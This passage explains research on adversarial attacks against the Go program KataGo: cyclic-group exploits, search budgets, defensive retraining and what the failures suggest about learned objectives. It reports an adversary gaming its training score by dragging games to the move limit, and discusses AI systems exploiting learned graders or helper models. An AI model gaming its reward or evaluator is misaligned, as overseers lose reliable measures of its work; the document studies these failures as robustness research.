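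The strength of the AlphaZero copy is uncertain because it never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues compared it with other programs and estimated that its strength is between that of a top-300 human player and slightly above that of the best human. The copy is also private, so outsiders cannot repeat the matches. Even so, these results make it unlikely that the problem comes only from something particular to KataGo.

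### Adding meaningless stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for Go programs' mistakes by editing positions instead of playing games. They took a position from a recorded game and added one or two stones that made no real difference, usually in an area that one player already controlled. Then they checked whether the program still chose a good move.

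KataGo with 800 visits served as the referee. An edited position counted as equivalent to the original if the referee's estimated chance of winning changed by no more than 10 percentage points. The attack succeeded if the program played well in the original position but chose a move in the edited one that lowered that estimate by at least 50 percentage points. In one example, KataGo with 50 visits should have captured a large white group, but after two irrelevant stones were added, it saved four of its own stones instead and let the white group live.

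Lan and colleagues tested KataGo on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. The table shows the share of games in which they found at least one position where the added stones led to a losing move:

| KataGo's visits per move | One added stone | Two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

Each game had about 600,000 edited positions on average, and a single bad move among them counted as a success, so the percentages do not measure how often KataGo goes wrong. All these searches also used fewer than the roughly 128 visits at which Wang and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman.

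Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. They could confirm that the program's new move was a mistake in all the cases where it had not searched, but in only 70% of the cases where it had, because those mistakes were less obvious.

Part of the effect comes from move order. KataGo's network receives the most recent moves as well as the board, and Lan and colleagues found that it relied heavily on the last one. They averaged its output with its output for the same board with the move history reordered. In tests without search, this cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 58% for one added stone, and from 100% to 89% for two.

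Wang and colleagues make a related criticism. In the edited history given to KataGo's network, KataGo has just played a pointless move, which would rarely happen in a real game. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would also have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could find bad positions but could not steer a program into them. They considered steering an open problem because they had dismissed the passing attack, on the grounds that KataGo would have won under realistic scoring. The cyclic adversary solved this problem for one type of position, since it reaches its loops from an empty board while KataGo chooses its own moves.

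## Did KataGo's own search help or hurt it against these attacks?

Search helped KataGo against both attacks, but it stopped only the passing attack. The cyclic adversary won fewer games as KataGo searched more, yet it still won most of them when KataGo used ten million visits per move. Search failed to correct KataGo's error there, but the experiments give little reason to think it ever made KataGo's moves worse in these games.

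### Win rates at different search budgets

KataGo needed only a little search to defeat the passing attack. Using 200 visits per move, the adversary won all 160 test games against KataGo without search, but only 15.3% of games against KataGo with 8 visits. Part of this drop occurred because the adversary's search modeled KataGo as playing without search. When Wang and colleagues made the adversary simulate KataGo's search, it won 87.8% of games at 8 visits and 8% at 16. With 32 or more visits, the attack no longer worked because KataGo's search reliably reached the end of the game, which was only two passes away.

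Search also protected KataGo from much cruder play. Without search, one network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to a program that placed its stones at random. With a search of 4 visits per move, it became much harder to beat.

The cyclic attack held up far better:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
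| 1 (no search) | Patched against early passing | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Original | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so their 95% intervals are wide, at about 69–91% and 58–84%. The difference between the two rows could be due to chance, but both are clearly below 97.3%. KataGo also lost by large margins. FAR AI lists eight sample games at ten million visits, and the adversary won six of them, each by at least 89.5 points.

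Wang and colleagues ran KataGo's search on 10 parallel threads at a million visits and on 1,024 threads at ten million, so that the games would finish in a reasonable time. Parallel threads make each visit somewhat less useful, so KataGo would probably have done better with ten million sequential visits.

The adversary's lead over the original KataGo shrank from about 620 Elo points to about 165 as KataGo's visits rose from 4,096 to ten million. KataGo gained roughly 460 points by searching about 2,400 times as much, whereas Wang and colleagues estimate that an older KataGo network gains 834 points in ordinary games from searching only 50 times as much.

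The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout, so at the highest visit count in the table KataGo used more than 16,000 times as many visits as its opponent. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits. Going beyond 600 did not help and may have hurt, so the adversary was not winning by looking further ahead.

Search increased the compute needed to develop the attack. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, the first version of the cyclic adversary that could beat KataGo without search took 164 GPU-days to train, while the version that won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits took about 1,206. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) measures the same progress in training steps. The adversary needed about 200 million to beat KataGo without search, and another 300 million to beat it reliably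 at 4,096 visits. After that, it needed little extra data to beat longer searches, although each training game took more compute to play.

### Three other reasons for the falling win rate

A lower win rate does not prove that KataGo had become better at judging loops. Wang and colleagues give three other possible explanations:

- The adversary predicts KataGo's replies from its policy network alone, and these predictions get worse as KataGo searches more.
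- KataGo with a very long search plays differently from the opponents the adversary trained against, so the adversary faces a distribution shift of its own.
- KataGo may form fewer loops when it searches more, without judging them any better. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and is therefore less likely to eat a poisonous one.

There is direct evidence for the first. The adversary lost 9 of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. A Go expert on the team found that in 5 of those losses, the adversary had trapped the loop and was certain to win, but then let KataGo break out. The researchers reran the adversary's search on those five positions, this time also simulating some of KataGo's search. Simulating 10 visits corrected two of the mistakes, 100 visits corrected three, and 100,000 corrected all five.

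If the adversary had won those five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%, so some of KataGo's apparent improvement came from the adversary's mistakes. This is not an exact correction, because better predictions might also have won the adversary a few more games at 4,096 visits.

### More time on lost positions

Testing KataGo on fixed positions avoids most of these problems, because the loop is already on the board and the adversary no longer has to predict anything. The Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won with the right move. Wang and colleagues then let KataGo search those positions for longer. They counted a move as inconclusive if it only postponed the decision, such as a threat the opponent had to answer.

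| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

This is the best evidence that search improved KataGo's judgment of the positions themselves. The sample is small and was hand-picked to have clear right and wrong answers. The games also came from an earlier version of the adversary that had trained only against searches of up to 256 visits.

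Positions from games against the finished adversary were harder for KataGo. The researchers took five from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits, again at its last chance to win, and gave it a billion visits for each. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is around a hundred times what programs typically use in computer tournaments.

One reason is that when the finished adversary beat the heavier search, the capture lay more moves ahead. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 of the adversary's wins against the lighter search and 25 against KataGo with ten million visits. They counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the earliest point at which it could happen. The average was 6.36 moves against the lighter search and 8.36 against the heavier one, a difference that would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time.

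The adversary had probably learned to prefer longer traps during its extra training. Selection could also contribute, because a long search lets KataGo avoid the short traps and lose only to the deeper ones. Wang and colleagues think this effect is small because the adversary still won most of its games at that level of search.

In six of the 25 games against the lighter search, the capture came only three moves after KataGo's mistake. Given 500,000 visits, KataGo found the right move in five of those six positions, and with 2.5 million it found the right move in the sixth. In the ten-million-visit games, the capture always came at least five moves after the mistake. Consistent with this, the adversary struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million training steps, when it began to produce longer traps.

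### KataGo's estimates in the games it lost

Even with 4,096 visits, as noted earlier, KataGo usually stayed more than 99% sure of winning until just before the capture.

Wang and colleagues measured these errors with cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a player is given a 99% chance of winning, the penalty is 0.01 if that player wins and 4.6 if they lose. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's average penalty stayed well above its self-play level until about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

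The estimate did not always fall in one step. In one game it swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272, during a ko (a fight in which players take turns recapturing the same point). In these games, the adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

Search can only choose well between moves if their estimated values differ. If KataGo estimates a 99% chance of winning whether it defends the loop or plays elsewhere, those estimates give the search little basis for spending more visits on the defence. KataGo's preference for larger wins could even make it less likely to defend, because a defensive move looks like a wasted turn if KataGo judges the group to be safe already.

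### Why longer searches missed the defence

In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explanation of the attack, KataGo's developer says that the misjudgment consistently appears when the board has a large loop and goes away when the position is edited to break the loop. Most of the positions the search examines below the root still contain the loop, so their evaluations share the same error, and averaging them cannot remove it.

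The search gets better information only when it reaches the capture or comes close to it, which requires following the adversary's attacking moves. Suppose 10% of visits follow the right attacking move each time it is the adversary's turn in the tree. A capture three moves after KataGo's mistake takes two such moves, so 1 visit in 100 reaches it. A capture nine moves after the mistake takes five, so only 1 visit in 100,000 reaches it. Those shares would grow once the search detected the danger, but they would grow little before then.

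Depth can't be the whole explanation, though. Three moves is a short sequence for a Go program, yet KataGo needed at least 50,000 visits to solve any of the six three-move traps. The policy network probably gave the necessary moves very low priors, because attacking or defending a group that seems safe looks pointless.

In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attacks on KataGo, KataGo's developer discusses one that exploits a blind spot shared by the policy and value networks. The developer says search corrects this blind spot more easily than it corrects the misjudgment of loops because the blind spot is only two or three moves long.

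This is partly inference, because Wang and colleagues report which moves KataGo chose in their position tests but not how its search distributed visits across the tree.

### When longer searches chose worse moves

KataGo's search does sometimes make its play worse in other positions. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested it on Go endgame puzzles that a separate program can solve exactly. On 22 of the harder puzzles, a strong KataGo network chose a correct move 61.8% of the time without search and 77.3% of the time with 100 visits. As the researchers doubled the number of visits ten times, up to 102,400, the success rate rose and then began to fall.

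In one puzzle, KataGo started choosing a winning move after 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing move when it searched for longer. It rated the two moves about equally, so small changes in the averages could decide between them. Husna and Müller also describe previous research on chess endgames in which Lc0's policy network preferred the correct move but a short search switched to a wrong one, which is amplification in the sense used earlier.

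These puzzles are finely balanced, with perfect play winning by half a point, whereas the adversary usually won FAR AI's sample games by more than a hundred points. So although the puzzles show that search can replace a good move with a bad one in programs of this kind, we can't infer from them how often this happened against the adversary.

### What "search amplifies value errors" could mean here

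The phrase could mean that KataGo's search made its play worse. Nobody has shown this for the cyclic attack. It would take a position where the policy network alone preferred a winning move and the search chose a losing one, and Wang and colleagues do not report the policy network's choices in the positions they tested. On average the evidence points the other way, because KataGo without search lost every game. Across the 16 positions that they searched at several budgets, a longer search never replaced a winning move with a losing one. (In one position KataGo did go from a winning move to an inconclusive one, and then back.)

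The experiments support the weaker claim that KataGo's search failed to correct the network's error, most clearly in the five positions where a billion visits were not enough. But "amplifies" is a misleading word for this, because the error was there before the search began, and more search removed it in many of the easier positions.

The phrase best fits the adversary. KataGo's developer estimates in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that large loops whose safety is really in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. The adversary set one up in nearly every game because it had trained on whatever beat KataGo and used search to predict KataGo's replies.

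The adversary's training and its search both mattered. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a later adversary won 81% of its games against a retrained KataGo when the adversary used search, and 13% when it did not. The adversary's optimisation turned an error that would rarely have lost KataGo a game into one that lost it almost every game, while KataGo's own search made the error somewhat harder to exploit.

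## Why does KataGo misjudge cyclic groups, and can training remove the fault?

The most likely explanation is that KataGo's network learned a shortcut for judging whether a group is alive, which works for ordinary groups but fails when a group forms a loop. Its training games contained too few loops to correct the mistake. Since December 2022, KataGo has also trained on positions with loops, and it now judges most of them correctly. But whenever researchers trained new adversaries against an improved network, they found another attack that worked, usually a new version of the cyclic attack.

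### A shortcut that counts the same eye twice

Soon after the attack became public, Wu offered an explanation in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, posting as lightvector. The network may judge a group by following its stones in every direction until each direction ends, adding up the eyes and liberties it finds. It would then treat the group as safe if the total is at least two eyes, or more liberties than the neighbouring groups have.

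For example, a long chain of stones may have only one eye. Counting eyes in both directions from a stone to the left of the eye gives zero on one side and one on the other, for a correct total of one. If the ends of the chain join into a loop, the same eye is counted from both sides and the total becomes two. The network then evaluates the group as alive, although the opponent can still capture it. Counting further around the loop would add the same eye repeatedly.

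According to Wu, a shortcut like this almost always works in natural games. Even when the count is wrong, the group is often alive anyway, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated rule.

A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* argues that researchers should look at eyes rather than liberties. Groups with two or more eyes almost always live, whatever surrounds them, so a network that counted one eye twice would rate the group as almost certainly safe. That would explain why KataGo was so confident in the games it lost.

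Loops also break the rule of thumb people use to spot false eyes, as Wu points out in *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a Go Magic interview published in March 2026. An eye is false if the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it in. Players usually check the four points diagonal to the eye, and if the opponent controls two or more, the eye is normally false. In a loop, the stones on either side of the eye also connect around the rest of the loop, so two eyes that look false can keep the whole group alive. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon. It confuses people at first, but they usually understand it soon after someone explains it, whereas networks seem to need a great many examples.

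Two observations fit the double-counting explanation, though they do not show that the network double counts. Wu found that editing the position to break the loop removes the misjudgment. Wu had also tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a couple of years before the attack, and both had a lot of trouble with cyclic groups.

### Where the network's calculations diverge

Wang and colleagues looked for the fault inside KataGo's network by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, so that a loop was complete in one and open in the other. The network processes a position in successive layers. Each layer produces 256 channels, which are grids of numbers covering the board.

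The two positions still produced fairly similar activations in layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the original network with a later one that had trained on loops. The later network's activations differed from the original's in much the same way that breaking the loop had changed them.

This suggests that training on loops mainly changed one stage of the network's calculation. It doesn't show what those channels calculate, so it can't confirm or rule out double counting. A more direct test would be to change only those channels and check whether KataGo's judgment of the group changes.

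### Too few loops in the training games

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the fault. When a program plays only itself, its opponent judges positions the same way it does, so training may never expose a weakness that both sides share. The main evidence is that other programs trained in the same way, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Sai, have the same weakness.

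However, a network trained without self-play can also have this weakness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Tai-Lin Wu and colleagues trained a small network of the usual design on a million games between strong human players. They then had it play the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a loop. The attack succeeded in about 70% of these 720 games.

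This network was far weaker than the best KataGo networks, so it may have lost some games for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that the rarity of loops matters more than the source of the games. Large loops are also rare in professional games, and Wu says it is hard to find enough natural examples to train on.

### Adding hand-made positions to training

KataGo's developers responded to the attack by starting some self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. These made up 0.08% of self-play games from December 2022, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players online found more kinds of loop that KataGo misjudged. The developers kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games.

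The original adversary's win rate fell steadily over several hundred million steps of KataGo's training. By May 2023, it won none of its 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary by continuing its training against the improved networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing loops.

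Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on loops for more than twice as long:

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
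| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger loop | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger loop | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The last column includes the compute for the earlier adversaries from which each one started.

In the gift attack, which does not use loops, KataGo places a stone that lets the adversary capture two of its stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would return the board to how it looked before the gift. The adversary arranges the position so that this ban rescues one of its own dead groups. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input marking the moves that superko forbids. According to FAR AI, KataGo has no valid reason to give up the stones. The attack works much less well when KataGo searches longer.

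While learning this attack, the adversary also found an unintended way to do well in training. It used long ko fights to prolong games to the 900-move limit, when the training software scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that the adversary might win games this way that it would have lost if play had continued, so they began scoring every game that reached the limit as a loss, or -1. The share of games reaching the limit fell from 59% to 22%. They then lowered the score to -1.6, worse than any normal loss, and the share fell to zero.

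### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues tried another defence, training KataGo against a series of adversaries instead of on hand-made positions. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they first trained KataGo, which played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then fine-tuned the adversary against the improved network.

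As it trained against each adversary, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of their games when using 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because games from every previous round stayed in its training data.

After the ninth round of defence, the researchers trained one more adversary in the series. They also trained two adversaries that had not taken part in the earlier rounds. All three used cyclic attacks:

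| Adversary | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last in the series | not listed | 59% | 42% |
| New, from an early version of the original adversary | 81% | 4% | not listed |
| New, from the finished original adversary | 91% | 5% | not listed |

The last adversary in the series took 26% as much compute to train as the KataGo network it attacked, counting all the earlier rounds on both sides. The new adversaries took 5% and 9%.

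The first of the new adversaries started from a version that had not yet learned to use loops, but it still found a cyclic attack. It leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture around a large KataGo loop. At the decisive moment, KataGo could save the loop by capturing some of these stones. Instead, it protects a connection between its own stones, which fills the loop's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole loop.

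The defence did help against the new adversaries when KataGo searched longer. Both stopped improving at win rates of only about 5% against 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had gone on to beat the 2022 network at that level and far beyond. But the network still isn't safe with long searches, since the last adversary in the series won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits after training against searches of at most 512.

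The defence also seems to have made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the retrained one, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo's network was convolutional, as were those of the other open-source Go programs known to have the weakness, and probably those of the closed-source ones. A convolutional layer calculates the numbers at each point from nearby points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. KataGo adds steps that combine information from the whole board, but most of its layers work locally. Wu suggested that this design might encourage the network to learn a local rule for life and death that fails on large groups.

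To test this idea, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer instead. This network divides the board into squares of two by two points, and every layer can directly combine information from any of them. The program learned from self-play games, using 563 GPU-days of training. FAR AI estimates that it is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, and it won two of its three games against professionals.

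An adversary fine-tuned against this program won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing loops. Even the original adversary, which was trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged loops on boards as small as 11×11, where information has a shorter distance to travel.

A program can therefore have this weakness without a convolutional network. This counts against one part of Wu's explanation but not the rest, because a transformer could learn the same shortcut from games with few loops. A much deeper transformer might do better. Fine-tuning the adversary for this attack took about 409 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters of what it took to train the transformer, on top of the 2,223 GPU-days used to train the original adversary.

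The network's design may still affect how often it makes the mistake. Ju and colleagues trained a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers on the same human games. The original adversary's success rate fell from 70% to 24%. The new network also predicted more accurately who would end up owning the stones in the loops. Its average squared error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network, where 0 is perfect and 4 means complete confidence in the wrong owner.

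Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against either network. KataGo's defences had also worked well against old adversaries before new ones defeated them, so this experiment does not show how well the mixed design would resist a new attack.

### Why old attacks stop working and new ones appear

A fixed adversary is easy to defend against because it plays much the same way every game. One of the cyclic adversaries in the first table almost always built the same shape inside the loop. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from that adversary and the gift adversary to the training data. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits.

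But the improved network hadn't learned to handle loops in general. The researchers fine-tuned an older cyclic adversary for 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo, and the adversary then won most of its games with a larger loop. They stopped training while it was still improving, because games against longer searches had come to require a lot of compute.

A person can defend against all these cyclic attacks in much the same way, by capturing the group inside the loop before the opponent captures the loop. The inner group has few liberties and cannot save itself, so even amateurs can do this almost every time. KataGo's networks seem to learn defenses that are more specific to each version of the attack. During the nine rounds, the adversaries put a small living group inside the loop, then a very large group, then small groups with one or more kos. Each change made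 the attack work again, at least against short searches.

Wu explains in the Go Magic interview that adding more examples is unlikely to cover every case, because the result of a race between two groups to capture each other can depend on how many liberties each has, which liberties they share, the size of their eyes, any kos, and whether other groups are involved. Just six such features with five variants each would give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A network can learn to judge most of them correctly and still fail on a few.

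Suppose training corrects KataGo's judgment of 99% of the cyclic groups it used to misjudge. An ordinary opponent would hardly ever create one of the remaining 1%, but an adversary can keep training until it finds one and then create it in every game.

Finding a new attack still takes far more computing than defending against a known one. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days used to train KataGo. This limited how many different attacks KataGo could train against.

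It is also hard to tell when a defence has worked, because a failed attack may only mean that the adversary trained badly. The adversaries from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did poorly against the networks they were meant to beat, which made those networks look safer. The last adversary beat all three networks, even when they used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier adversaries had kept refining weak attacks and missed better ones. The original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

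The defences did make KataGo harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues noted that fine-tuning an attack against the improved KataGo took more compute for each gain in win rate than the original attack had. They think much more defensive training of this kind could plausibly make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical.

### Defences that nobody has tried on KataGo's loops

Tseng and colleagues propose several other approaches, but did not test them.

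One approach is to make new attacks easier to find, so that KataGo can train against many more of them. In latent adversarial training, for instance, researchers cause mistakes by altering a network's internal activations, instead of searching for whole games that would cause them.

Another approach is to train against a population of different opponents. A loop specialist that otherwise plays badly would soon disappear from ordinary self-play, because each new network replaces the last. The method policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keeps a collection of strategies and repeatedly trains new ones to beat a mixture of them. A specialist could stay in the collection as long as it exposed a weakness. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, also trained against a varied group of opponents. Wang and colleagues warn that these methods need more computation than self-play.

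A third approach aims directly for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching. In a two-player game with a winner and a loser, an adversary cannot exploit a player who follows such a strategy. Programs using counterfactual regret minimisation, a method for approaching an equilibrium, have beaten professional poker players, but the method is hard to apply to very large games. DeepNash, another DeepMind program, uses a different method that worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree about 10^175 times larger than that of Go. That makes the method promising for Go, but a strategy that only approximates an equilibrium can still have weaknesses.

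All the experiments so far kept KataGo's network frozen while the adversary trained. A program that continued to learn could respond as soon as an opponent started winning in an unusual way. This defence would work best for a program that runs only on a company's servers, because an attacker would have to practise against the live system. KataGo is free to download, so an attacker could first develop an attack on a private copy.

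### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's networks have changed a lot since these tests. The project released a larger and much stronger convolutional network in May 2024, according to the update log on KataGo's training site. Tseng and colleagues did not test it, because they would have had to update their own version of the software. Outside contributors provided two more strong networks in March and April 2026.

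In July 2026, KataGo's developers released its first transformer networks, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. Self-play began switching to them in August, and a transformer now has the highest reliable rating in the main training run. The developers think that training problems are still limiting these networks.

The log measures playing strength in games between KataGo networks, which do not test resistance to adversarial attacks. The earlier vision transformer lost to cyclic attacks, so the new design alone is no reason to expect the weakness to be gone. But that transformer was much weaker than KataGo's and had no special training on loops, so its results may not carry over.

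In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the research problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on every position of this kind.

In *go lives* (2026), Lantz reports the view of Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, that the most obvious forms of the attack no longer work against KataGo. But Morse expects that many other exploitable patterns exist, most of them harder for people to understand than loops. This is an experienced player's opinion, not the result of a systematic test.

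The interview followed a three-game match in July 2026 between KataGo and Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin won 2-1 with a two-stone handicap, which Morse values at about 18 points. According to Morse, the cyclic attack played no part in Shin's wins. Shin won the second game after surviving a difficult fight, and the third by giving up some of the initial lead to keep the position simple.

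## What do the Go results imply for objectives that are only partly explicit?

KataGo's newer networks judge most loops correctly, but the games that its 2022 network lost are still a clear example of an agent with the right goal and the wrong estimates. They support a general argument about partly explicit objectives:

1. KataGo's final criterion, the score of a finished game, was correct and exact.
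2. Its moves depended on a learned estimate of that criterion.
3. The estimate was badly wrong in positions that an opponent could bring about.
4. So a correct written goal did not secure correct moves.

### Testing each step

The final criterion did not cause the losses, because KataGo's utility formula always ranks a win above a loss, even though it contains one learned prediction. KataGo also lost the cyclic games by large margins, so its moves were bad for the score as well as the result.

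Step 2 is slightly too narrow. It should cover everything the program learned, not just its estimate of the result, because KataGo without search relies on its policy network alone, and it lost every game to the cyclic adversary. The step is also true only as a matter of degree, because search can bring in exact scores. Those scores were enough to defeat the passing attack, but in the cyclic games the final score was too many moves away for search to reach.

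Step 3 depends on what the value network estimates. It learns to predict the results of self-play, not of perfect play. If neither player would find the capture, an estimate of 99% could be roughly right about self-play and still badly wrong about the result under perfect play. Part of the gap may therefore come from the training target rather than from how well the network learned it.

A single counterexample is enough to show that a correct criterion does not guarantee correct action, but not how often learned estimates fail. As Wang and colleagues point out, KataGo was bound to have weak spots because nobody can compute optimal play in Go. It was surprising, though, that the mistake was so large and that a near-beginner could have avoided it.

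The explicit objective was still useful. It provided the results KataGo trained on, and it made the failure obvious because anyone could count the stones and see who had lost. If a learned model had also judged the finished games, it might have scored some of those losses as wins.

### Does superhuman skill bring robustness?

Wang and colleagues, some of them at FAR AI, draw the broader lesson that "capabilities are not enough" and developers have to work on robustness separately. They attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo plays far above human level, and in Go every opponent is trying to win, so strength in ordinary games should go together with resistance to attack.

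*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* gives two more reasons to expect robustness in Go. An attacker can only make legal moves, and there is no basic conflict between playing well on average and being hard to exploit. The paper argues that if developers cannot make a program robust even under these conditions, more open-ended applications will probably be harder to make robust. FAR AI repeats this conclusion in *Beyond the Board*.

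That inference assumes Go is a favourable case, which is only partly true. A single stone can decide whether a large group lives, so a small misjudgment can reverse the result, and the opponent gains exactly what KataGo loses. The nine rounds of defensive training also seem to have made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they suggest attacking strong programs in other games to test this.

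"Robust" can also mean several things. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* separates three:

- **Human robustness.** Nobody can make the program commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit.
- **Training-compute robustness.** Training an adversary that beats the program takes a great deal of computing.
- **Inference-compute robustness.** The program can efficiently overcome its weaknesses by searching longer.

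KataGo clearly lacks human robustness. It did better on the other two measures after defensive training, when some new adversaries stalled at win rates of about 5% against KataGo using 4,096 visits. The evidence therefore supports the claim that superhuman skill does not automatically make a program robust, but it does not show that skill and robustness are unrelated or that no amount of defensive work would be enough.

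### Without an opponent

Apparently nobody exploited KataGo's flaw in three years of ordinary use, and an opponent had to search for it. Someone who only wanted a strong sparring partner could reasonably have ignored it.

Humans have blind spots too, but nobody has searched for them in the same way. The cyclic adversary played about a million games against an opponent that never learned from a loss. A human champion would remember the trick after a few defeats, but a million attempts against a champion with no memory of earlier games might well turn up a losing habit. The Go results show that KataGo's mistakes differ from human ones, so human experience is a poor guide to finding them.

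Go is also zero-sum, so one side's loss is the other's gain. Wang and colleagues name automated trading and autonomous vehicles as areas where similar failures could be disastrous. Trading closely resembles Go in this respect, because traders profit from a rival program's errors. Other road users usually gain nothing from a car's mistake, so a rare fault would usually show up only as often as the situations that trigger it.

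The adversary can be another AI system, even if no person is trying to cause a mistake. Developers often use one learned model, a helper, to train or check another. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that the main system is more likely to exploit the helper if training rewards it for the helper's scores, or if it understands its own situation. The risk is smaller if the main system is optimised for something largely unrelated to the helper's output. The risk also depends on how capable the main system is and how much computing it can use to find an exploit.

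An agent's own search can have a similar effect, even without an opponent. Suppose a learned evaluator overrates one in every thousand options so badly that it scores them above all others. An agent that considers one random option picks an overrated one 0.1% of the time. With the same evaluator, an agent that considers 100 random options and takes the highest-rated picks an overrated one about 10% of the time, and with 1,000 options it does so 63% of the time.

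### Turner's case against optimising a grader

Alex Turner made the general case against such designs in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022). He considers systems in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. If the actor aims only for a high score, a plan that fools the grader serves it as well as one that deserves the score. There are so many possible plans that no realistic grader will judge them all correctly, so a strong enough search will tend to find plans that exploit the grader's mistakes. Turner therefore wants designers to avoid this structure instead of trying to perfect the grader. His argument also covers agents whose ultimate aim is an overseer's approval.

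In the discussion that followed, one objection was that a clever agent could treat its scoring of outcomes as correct by definition, but its predictions of which outcome a plan leads to as fallible. Thinking about its prediction errors would then help it avoid plans that merely look good. But a participant pointed out that such an agent no longer fits Turner's description, because it cares about the actual outcome and not the grade.

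KataGo falls between these descriptions. It can score finished games exactly, but its search mostly compares fallible predictions of the outcome. KataGo also estimates the error in its predictions, which is a small step towards the self-protection that the objection describes, but this estimate can share the original mistake.

Another critic thought Turner had moved the conflict without removing it. An agent that avoids fooling itself still decides what counts as being fooled, and a plan that its programmer sees as an exploit may look to the agent like a brilliant idea. The critic also thought the argument worked only against simple graders that never change. Turner later attributed much of the disagreement to unclear writing and revised the essay.

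There was also a practical objection that an agent that does not search for the highest-scoring plan may lose to one that does. The reply was that such a search wastes effort, because the agent then has to protect its evaluator from its own planning.

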